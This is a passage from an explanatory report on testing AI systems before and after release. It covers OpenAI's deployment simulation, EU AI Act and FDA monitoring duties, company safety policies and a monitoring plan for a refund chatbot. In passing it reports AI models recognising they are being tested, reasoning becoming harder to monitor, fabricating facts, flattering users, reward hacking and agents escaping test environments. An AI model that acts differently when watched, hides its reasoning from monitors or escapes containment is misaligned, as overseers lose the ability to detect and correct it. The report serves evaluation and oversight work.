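Two further tests, private to OpenAI, brought the range to 98.9 to 100 per cent for conventional tests. The model mostly identified conventional tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified often involved homework or people informally trying out the model's abilities.

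Evaluation awareness was slightly lower in the simulated conversations than in real ones. A reply in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and other surprises can make a model suspect a test and are more common in real use. If so, the lower figure is another sign that the simulation is not fully realistic.

The conventional tests in this comparison do not include Challenging Prompts, which come from real conversations. OpenAI says that such tests do not have the same problem with models recognising that they are being tested. The study therefore shows that simulated conversations are harder to recognise than artificial tests, but not that they are harder to recognise than difficult prompts from real users.

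GPT-5.2 is also no longer a current model. According to Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and Apollo Research concluded that this seriously weakened its tests of Astra. That makes realistic conversations more valuable for testing.

OpenAI also reports that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well its written reasoning reveals what it is doing, has decreased. This is a problem for the simulation because the graders for misaligned actions rely on that reasoning. For example, they count a fabricated fact when the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. If a future model stops writing such thoughts down, the measured rate could fall while the behaviour continued. Repeating the measurement after release would not reveal the problem because it uses the same graders.

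### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on the state of files and websites at the time. If the retailer replayed last month's disputes with a live refund tool, the new model could send real refunds to customers who had already settled. But without realistic tool responses, the simulation might not show how the agent would behave.

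OpenAI's solution is to have another language model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, its programming agent, with GPT-5.4. They had GPT-5.5 take over the last part of each session while GPT-5.4 produced the tool responses. To do this, GPT-5.4 could use the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services.

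OpenAI measured realism by showing GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same session and asking which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, GPT-5.4 would pick the simulated version half the time. It picked the simulated version 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulating model had no aids, and 49.5 per cent of the time when that model had all four.

This is a large improvement, but the same model imitated the tools and judged the results, and a different judge might notice flaws that GPT-5.4 misses. Simulated GPT-5.4 sessions had failure rates close to those of real ones, which is more reassuring. OpenAI says the difference is just about within the margin of error. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The paper does not compare that prediction with GPT-5.5's later behaviour, so the method has not yet passed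 the test for agents that it passed for chat.

The original session is also less useful when the new model takes a very different path, which is especially likely when it fails in a new way. For example, if GPT-5.5 contacts a server that no earlier model contacted, the imitating model has no record of how that server would respond.

### A version for outsiders

OpenAI cannot give its users' conversations to outside researchers, but a public collection called WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models each write new replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models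 would do better in a category 63.9 per cent of the time.

These results are useful even though the conversations are two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the public chats even prompted calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the graders made the forecasts only somewhat worse on average. Forecasts of concealed uncertainty worsened most, with errors about three times as large.

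WildChat is a poor basis for predicting how agents behave. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents than for the others. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include those six, so they probably calculated the two figures differently. Both sets of results still suggest that old chats are much less useful for predicting behaviour in agents than in ordinary conversation.

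Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Their ranking was almost the same as one based on Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, for the 11 models that appeared in both. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this does not remove the concern.

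All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which built the models, wrote the graders and holds the private data. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes the results but does not test them independently. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi discusses the simulation's findings for GPT-5.5 and judges that the changes roughly cancel out overall, but does not test the method. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a replication.

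Outsiders could repeat the WildChat forecasts, but they would need OpenAI's real failure rates to check them. If OpenAI published its forecasts before each release and let an independent group measure the outcomes, readers would not have to rely on the company's word. OpenAI already uses the method regularly. It says it ran the simulation before releasing GPT-5.5 and that the system card for GPT-5.6 includes forecasts based on both ChatGPT and internal traffic.

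### What old conversations leave out

The clearest weakness of deployment simulation is that it is likely to miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 9.5 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. A developer would need to simulate about 30 million conversations for a 95 per cent chance, and the audit would still have to detect what might be a single bad reply. OpenAI does not expect its current simulations to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

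Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose that all the failures occur in the 1 per cent of conversations that concern dangerous chemicals, at a rate of 1 in 100,000. A sample of a million such conversations would contain about 10 failures, and multiplying the measured rate by 1 per cent would give the overall rate of 1 in 10 million. This works only if the developer knows which conversations are risky, so red-teaming is still necessary for unfamiliar dangers.

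The simulation also produces only one new reply per conversation. It includes long conversations in proportion to how often people have them, but the old model wrote all the earlier replies. If a new model tends to flatter people a little more with each message, the simulation will show the first increase but not the cumulative effect of 200 such replies. In early experiments, OpenAI found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates, but those estimates are averages, which can hide failures in very long conversations. Replaying conversations one at a time also cannot show what happens when many agents communicate, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face.

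New abilities are a deeper problem, because people would not have asked the old model for things they knew it could not do. If the retailer's next chatbot can assess damage from a photograph, last year's conversations contain no photographs of scratched tables, whether genuine or doctored by fraudsters. The forecast may be accurate for the old kinds of request but miss the part of the system most likely to fail. A limited release would start to provide conversations that use the new ability.

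OpenAI's sample also leaves out much of its current traffic, including temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, and everyone who has not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It also excludes requests that other companies send through OpenAI's programming interface. The retailer's chatbot would use that interface, so even a perfect forecast for ChatGPT would not cover how the new model behaves with the retailer's customers.

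The retailer could run its own simulation if its privacy terms allow it. Before switching to a new model, it could take 10,000 recent customer messages, remove the personal details, connect a dummy refund tool and have the old and new models reply to each message. Staff could grade a few hundred pairs of replies without knowing which model wrote which, and software could check the rest for wrongful refunds. A month after the switch, the retailer could apply the same checks to real conversations and see which forecasts were wrong.

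## Rules that require testing after release

Nobody requires the retailer to recheck its chatbot a month after changing the model, but the law requires, or will soon require, some other systems to be evaluated after release. Several AI companies have written similar rules for themselves. The European Union's AI Act covers finished systems and the general-purpose models behind them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical software agree with it in advance on future changes and how to test them. Company policies also cover training, but companies can change their own policies.

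| Rules | Phases they reach | What triggers a new evaluation | Who sees the results | If the duty is neglected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Release to end of use | A substantial change; no fixed interval for retesting | The provider, and authorities on request | Mainly national enforcement, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| AI Act: models with systemic risk | The model's whole life | Largely the company's own framework | The company and the EU's AI Office | Fines, restrictions or a recall |
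| FDA change plans | Adaptation | A change described in the plan | The FDA reviews the plan, the maker tests each change | The maker may be selling an unauthorised version |
| OpenAI's policies | Training, internal use and release | A move to the next stage | Mostly OpenAI's managers and a board committee | Mostly up to OpenAI |

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for high-risk uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The rules also cover AI built into some regulated products, such as medical devices. The retailer's support chatbot probably falls outside these categories. But if the retailer bought a system to sort job applications, the company selling it would have to keep monitoring it after the sale. The Act calls that company the provider, even if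 another company made the underlying model.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* contains the amended text of the duty. The provider must write a monitoring plan and collect data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, from deployers or other sources. It uses the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, it must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. For example, if applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots, a CV-screening system developed on human-written CVs might favour users of one particular chatbot.

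Article 72 does not specify how often to repeat a test or how far performance may fall. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider described in the first assessment do not count as substantial. A provider that leaves its software alone while the applicants change therefore has no fixed date for running its tests again, although its monitoring should reveal any fall in performance.

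None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in the AI Omnibus, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Rules for stand-alone systems, such as the one that sorts applications, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

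The Omnibus also gave the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template for monitoring plans. The earlier text, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, required a legal act by February 2026 with a template and a list of what each plan must include. The new deadline could leave providers three months to adapt their plans before the first duties begin. Providers of medical devices and some financial services can add the new requirements to monitoring they already do, so they will probably have less work.

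### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Developers of general-purpose models already have duties under the Act. The strictest apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers of these models must evaluate them (including with adversarial tests), reduce their risks, protect them from cyberattack and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights under an open licence does not exempt a developer. The duties began on 2 August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

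A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes what OpenAI has committed to under the EU rules. The company reconsiders at least every six months whether its risk reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if a new integration increases the risk. The second requirement matters more because problems can arise well within six months, as when OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days.

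The Commission's AI Office first used its new powers in August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some questions were about outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release.

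On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about agents that had escaped from test environments. The office asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

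Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Any reporting duty has this basic weakness, because a company can only report the incidents it notices.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above 500 million euros. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern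 mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Even a recall cannot retrieve open weights that people have already downloaded. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November described the Commission as still gathering information about incidents. It also summarised an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results itself. The Commission can already evaluate a model if a company's answers are insufficient, but it needs skilled staff to do this well.

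### The FDA's plans for future changes

Medical software often needs updates, and a full review of each one would be slow. The FDA therefore lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The agency's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely impact.

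Suppose a company sells a program that finds broken bones in X-rays. Its plan might look like this:

1. **The change.** Once a year, the company will retrain the program on images from new types of scanner. The program will still look only for fractures in adults.
2. **The test.** The new version must find more than 92 per cent of fractures in images it has never seen, with 95 per cent confidence, on both old and new scanners.
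3. **The expected effect.** Accuracy should improve on new scanners. It might fall on old ones, so the company will test those separately and keep the previous version ready.

Whether the new version passes depends partly on the number of test images. If it finds 475 of 500 fractures, or 95 per cent, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points and it passes. If it finds 95 of 100, the margin is about 4 points, so its true rate could be below 92 per cent and it fails.

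A fixed standard is also safer than comparing each version only with the previous one. If a rule allows each update's detection rate to be one percentage point lower than the last, eight updates could lower the rate from 95 to 87 per cent without breaking the rule.

Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the company can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Other changes may still need a new submission, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which ones do (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). In this example, the company would need a new submission to use the program on children or to look for tumours. It could not release a retrained version under the plan if that version had failed its test.

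The FDA reviews the tests in advance but does not approve the results of every update. This saves time, but a test that misses an important failure may stay in use for years. The approach suits a narrow program better than a general chatbot. A plan for updating GPT-4o would have caught the flattery only if it had included a test for flattery.

FDA guidance creates no legally enforceable responsibilities, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out. But the law does require a device to be authorised before its maker can sell it. A company that makes a significant change outside its plan without the required review is selling a version that the FDA has not authorised.

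Drift is a larger gap, because a change plan applies only when the maker alters the software. The surge in sepsis alerts in spring 2020 came from a change in the patients, so no such plan would have triggered a test. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including how to detect drift, but the request did not create any new duties.

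### What companies require of themselves

AI companies began publishing safety policies for their most capable models in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such policies. In three policies it compared, companies typically planned to evaluate models during training, before deployment and after deployment.

OpenAI has two such documents. Its own standard, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets capability levels for severe risks. The company will not deploy a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model rated Critical needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August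 2026 and that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs.

The other document is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It treats the abilities found in a single round of testing as a minimum, because users may find ways to get more out of a model. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. These conditions would be good retest triggers if the company also had to evaluate the model again when they arose, but the framework says only that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life.

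It also covers only severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars of damage. It would not normally cover a chatbot that flatters its users or pays the wrong refunds. Such failures are much more common, so most testing for them depends on other company practices.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The third version, in force since February 2026, is built around Risk Reports and drops the company's earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A company can make this kind of change on its own, whereas the EU needed new legislation to postpone its monitoring duties.

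In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed stricter rules for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training of a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

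Under the proposal described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. If four managers judged a dangerous run independently and each had an even chance of objecting, at least one would object 94 per cent of the time. But they would read the same document and work for the same company, so the protection would be weaker. The proposal would also make managers' performance reviews depend partly on safety, and pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

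Other parts of the proposal deal with problems that emerged in the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them and monitor runs in progress. They would also track whether a model recognises tests, and set levels of recognition that would block it from proceeding. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release.

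On 18 November, OpenAI described its rules for those later phases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. OpenAI also monitors most uses of its frontier models, including all internal uses with tools. These rules cover more phases than the September proposal does, but the reviews happen when a model moves to a new stage. If a model stayed in public use for a year, OpenAI would have to rely on monitoring to find problems unless an update led to another review.

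A company that breaks its own policy may face few consequences beyond criticism and lost trust. Publishing the policy can change that, especially where a law requires publication, as in California. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These are claims in a lawsuit, which OpenAI can contest.

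### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

Outsiders can check a company's claims better if they work inside the company. Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised in September 2026 to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

According to ITPro, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce will study OpenAI's alignment evaluations to find what they miss. The first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they will provide little direct evidence about how the public uses the models over months.

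Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will spend four months on four claims, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not induce such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms that information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

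These terms allow Apollo to publish bad news, but critics consider the access much narrower than Altman promised. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

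The arrangement is better than relying only on OpenAI's own reports, but Von Arx is right that talking freely to staff helps outsiders find problems they did not know to look for. Apollo can investigate its four claims with the data it has requested, but an employee may know about a problem the agreement does not cover.

### A legal duty without an agreed method

The Omnibus postponed the EU's monitoring duties, but the delay alone does not create a way to carry them out. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) contrasts Article 72 with NIST's findings and concludes that there are no validated methods, agreed metrics or standard processes for monitoring AI systems in use.

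Suppose the system that sorts job applications receives 1,000 of them and passes 50 to a recruiter. The retailer can learn whether those 50 applicants were suitable, but not whether the other 950 were. The provider could truthfully report that 45 of the 50 were good candidates even if the system had rejected the 30 best applicants. Another provider might have recruiters read a random sample of the rejected applications. Both could claim to monitor performance, but only the second would have a chance of finding good applicants whom the system had rejected.

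There is a reasonable case for creating the duty before the methods are ready, because providers will have to start collecting the data researchers need to develop better methods. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for this unless they are required to. However, regulators may accept a well-written plan that measures the wrong thing. Gauci recommends common technical standards and clearer guidance on monitoring plans, which would reduce that risk.

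According to Arab48, Virkkunen defends the EU's approach by citing a scientific panel of 60 experts and the advice companies receive on evaluating their models. Britain's AI Security Institute has chosen to work on methods without imposing duties. The institute acknowledges in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress in AI has outpaced several practices for managing risk. It wants to work with companies to develop better practices, which could later become formal standards.

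OpenAI supports both standards and legal duties. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that the company has asked for shared definitions of high-quality evidence. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States. Companies that help write the standards may favour tests they already pass, but they also have most of the data and experience, so regulators can hardly write useful standards without their help. As one safeguard, regulators could require each company to register its measures and passing thresholds with them before it collects any data.

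## Finding gaps and writing a plan for every phase

Before a company can commit to measures and passing thresholds, it has to know which conditions its tests leave out. It can find these gaps by filling in a coverage matrix, comparing its test inputs with real use, tracing incidents back to the tests that should have caught them, or asking outsiders to look for failures it hasn't listed. Each method misses different gaps, so the company should use more than one.

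### Empty cells in the matrix

The retailer can fill in a matrix before it has any users. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) did the same for public benchmarks, comparing 40 of them with a list of risks. Most risk categories were the main focus of at least one benchmark, but no benchmark focused mainly on errors that cascade through a multi-step plan, or on actions based on hallucinations (false information that a model makes up). A refund agent could fail in both ways at once by inventing a delivery date, deciding that the parcel is late and paying compensation.

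Counting test questions adds detail but can mislead. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) matched about 195,000 benchmark questions to the systemic risks in the EU's code of practice. Harmful manipulation accounted for 88.2 per cent of the questions, cyber offence for 0.8 per cent and loss of control for 0.4 per cent. These figures depend heavily on how the questions were matched to risks. About 94 per cent of the "manipulation" questions tested hallucination or discriminatory bias, and a model can get a date wrong without manipulating anyone. The share for cyber offence is small, but it still amounts to about 1,600 questions, which might be enough if they are good.

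A matrix cannot show a phase or failure that its author forgot, and a filled cell may contain a poor test.

### Comparing tests with real use

Nubank, a digital bank, has an AI agent that helps customers in Brazil with card deliveries. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,000 real conversations with 1,000 in which a language model played the customer.

| Conversations with | Real | Simulated |
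|---|---|---|
| At most 50 words from the customer | 89.0% | 22.4% |
| At least 200 words from the customer | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| At most two customer messages | 36.8% | 16.4% |
| At least eight customer messages | 10.6% | 25.2% |

Real customers wrote far less than simulated ones. This matters if an agent handles short messages badly, for example by guessing at missing details. Suppose it fails in 5 per cent of conversations with at most 50 customer words and in 1 per cent of longer ones. Its failure rate would be 1.9 per cent across the simulated conversations and 4.6 per cent across the real ones. Testers can correct for this by weighting the failure rate for each length by that length's share of real conversations.

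The simulation was still somewhat useful for comparing versions of the agent. It correctly identified the best and worst of four versions but swapped the middle two, which is weak evidence because a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six. Simulation also helped the team choose a new model for a later version. In a live test, that model raised by 8.8 percentage points the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human. The researchers work for Nubank or for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

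The retailer should compare its tests with real use by length, language, tools and user group. It should also check combinations of these, because tests can match real use on each one separately and still miss some combinations. For example, the tests could have the same shares of German conversations (20 per cent) and long conversations (10 per cent) as real use, but include no long German conversations.

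*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company that did something similar for requests involving tools, which made up 12 per cent of its traffic. It matched a test set to real requests by subject, number of tools, stage of the dialogue and number of steps. It then removed ambiguous cases so that a program could score the rest reliably, but this reduced coverage of requests that need free-text answers. A team that filters its tests like this should compare them with real requests again afterward.

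A comparison with real use cannot cover a phase that has not begun. It is also limited to features that somebody recorded.

### Working back from incidents

After an incident, the retailer can ask whether a relevant test existed, whether it ran on the version that failed and whether its inputs resembled the incident. If all three answers are yes, the grader may be at fault, or someone may have ignored a bad result. Each of these problems needs a different fix. For example, OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy, and Anthropic's evaluations were too noisy to reveal its serving faults.

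Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide based on its own and its customers' work, suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Once the agent passes these tasks, teams can add them to a regression suite, a set of tests that the system should keep passing after every change. A test based on a failure should cover the general problem as well as the exact incident. If the agent refunded the same coat twice because the customer opened a second chat, the retailer should also test what happens when a customer claims a refund by chat and then claims it again by email.

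This method works only for incidents that somebody notices. Customers who receive money they are not owed seldom complain. For other failures, the retailer can use capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, to estimate how many it is missing. Suppose complaints reveal 40 wrongly refused refunds in a month, a separate staff review finds 30, and 12 cases appear in both. The reviewers found 12 of the 40 cases known from complaints, or 30 per cent. If they also found 30 per cent of all cases, there were about 100, and 42 appeared in neither check. The estimate is too low if the cases customers complain about tend to be the ones reviewers find easily.

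### Asking outsiders

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red-teaming has become too narrow. It began as a way to challenge an organisation's assumptions, but AI companies mostly use it to find flaws in models they have already built. The paper recommends that teams of technical and non-technical people examine a system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement.

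The retailer could invite a fraud investigator, a consumer lawyer and a support worker from a German competitor. Each should write a list of possible failures before seeing the retailer's list, which might otherwise limit their thinking. If every guest identifies several serious failures that the retailer missed, the retailer's list is probably far from complete. Finding no new failures would be mildly reassuring, although people from similar backgrounds may overlook the same things.

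Adding another public benchmark is less likely to help. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examined 210 benchmarks and found that most test predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Outsiders can go beyond such a list, but they cannot tell the retailer how often a failure will happen. They may also miss problems that only someone with access to the logs or the staff would notice.

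### Frameworks for the whole lifecycle

Several published frameworks organise this work, and they differ in where an evaluator starts. CIRCLE, by Schwartz and colleagues, starts with the people a system will affect. Its example is a school chatbot that teachers might rely on too much. Evaluators turn this worry into something they can observe, such as how often a teacher checks AI-written quizzes against the required learning outcomes. They then run trials with teachers, analyse the results, explain them to the school and continue monitoring. Each of the six stages produces a document that the next stage uses.

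This approach could add a column to the retailer's matrix. Support staff might say they worry about customers who give up on a refund they are owed. The three existing columns, for wrong information, wrongful payments and leaked data, don't cover this.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, start with the claim that the evidence has to support, and they want developers to design the measurements before deployment. Information about failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody recorded it from the beginning. Their "evaluation contract" has five parts, which the retailer could fill in like this:

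- **Claim:** the agent pays no more than 1 wrongful refund per 1,000 refund requests.
- **Exposure:** the number of refund requests, not of all conversations. Ten wrongful refunds are 0.05 per cent of 20,000 conversations but 0.5 per cent of 2,000 refund requests.
- **Domain:** customers in five countries, including those with long disputes.
- **Capture:** how the retailer detects and records a wrongful refund.
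- **Governance:** who can see the data, who grades it and who can check the grading.

This table compares the two with other approaches.

| Source | What an evaluator does | Whether anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues | Turns the concerns of affected people into measures, then tests and monitors | Hypothetical school example |
| Lin and colleagues | Specifies a claim and the data it needs before release | Conceptual, based on problems with driverless-car data |
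| Majumdar and colleagues | Challenges assumptions at seven stages | Proposal only |
| *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* | Picks the most important user journeys, then combines three methods in three phases | Google cites its Gemini 4 safety report as an example of the first phase |
| Anthropic | Builds automated tests from failures and adds monitoring, live comparisons and human review | Based on practice, without a controlled comparison |
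| Alcobaça and colleagues | Simulates customers, screens each new version, then runs a live test | Used at Nubank, but only for choosing versions |

The approaches backed by the most practical experience cover fewer phases or give less detail about the late ones. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI website, also recommends testing throughout the lifecycle but does not explain how. None of the sources in the table shows that teams using its approach find more failures than other teams. Researchers could test this by planting 20 faults in a chatbot, giving it to ten teams, and having five of them follow a framework.

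Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower and more expensive than automated benchmarks, and that many individual teams may be unable to use it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026), a paper from the same research forum, notes that many organisations adopting AI have no evaluation capability of their own and rely on whatever tools are available.

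### A plan for a refund agent

The retailer can combine the useful parts of these frameworks without adopting any of them in full. The plan below is for its support chatbot once the chatbot can issue refunds. The thresholds are invented, and a real team would base them on how much harm it is willing to risk.

| Phase | Question | Test | Data to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Does the agent follow the refund rules? | Run 300 core cases with a dummy refund tool, including 50 long disputes | Every tool call, the policy version and the final refund record |
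| Limited release: 2% of customers, refunds up to €20 | Does it also follow them with real customers? | Grade every refund request and read all conversations of more than ten messages | Language, length, amount, outcome and complaints |
| Scaling: all customers, refunds up to €50 | Do new languages, fraud or heavy traffic cause failures? | Use cases by native speakers, hire fraud specialists and plant personal data during a load test | Traffic, data-scanner results and failures by language |
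| Adaptation | Has a change made anything worse? | Repeat the core cases, replay recent conversations with a dummy tool, then try the change on 2% of customers | Versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy in each conversation |
| Sustained operation | Have the customers, products or disputes changed? | Send known questions daily and compare the tests with real use monthly | Mix of requests, length of disputes and repeat claims |
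| Retirement | Can the old agent still pay money or reveal data? | Try its old passwords and follow 50 open disputes to their end | Remaining connections, transferred disputes and deleted data |

| Phase | Responsible | Retest trigger | Condition for pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Lead engineer | Any change to the prompt, tools or rules | Any refund to an unverified customer blocks the release |
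| Limited release | Head of support | A kind of request missing from the tests reaches 1% of traffic | Three wrongful refunds in a day, or one leak of customer data |
| Scaling | Head of support, with the fraud team | A new country, a higher refund limit or a doubling of traffic | Five wrongful refunds among 1,000 graded requests in a day, or one leak |
| Adaptation | Engineer who makes the change | Any change, including a model update by the provider | Any core case that used to pass now fails repeatedly |
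| Sustained operation | Named duty manager | Six months since the last full test, or a marked shift in requests | Same limits as for scaling |
| Retirement | Data-protection officer | Discovery of a connection that nobody had listed | Any payment by the old agent stops the handover |

To pause the chatbot, the retailer should usually switch off its refund tool and send refund requests to staff. The chatbot can still answer questions about opening hours. After a data leak, the retailer should also cut off the chatbot's access to order histories. Kim and colleagues suggest asking an organisation's leaders who monitors the system and what would cause them to shut it down. The duty manager needs the authority to do this at night without first finding a director.

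The core cases should include both refunds the agent ought to grant and ones it ought to refuse. Anthropic also recommends running each case several times, because an agent's behaviour varies between runs.

Retest triggers work best when the team sets them in advance, before anyone is under pressure to explain away a bad result. The law sets some triggers for other kinds of system, but the retailer has to choose its own. Its plan calls for a retest when the software changes or when requests shift. It also sets a fixed date for a retest, because staff may miss gradual drift.

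The threshold for a shift should be high enough that chance alone rarely reaches it. If 2 per cent of requests are normally in Polish, a daily sample of 1,000 will contain about 20, give or take 4 or 5. A count of 25 could easily be chance, but 40 would be a good reason to run the Polish tests again.

### How many conversations a comparison needs

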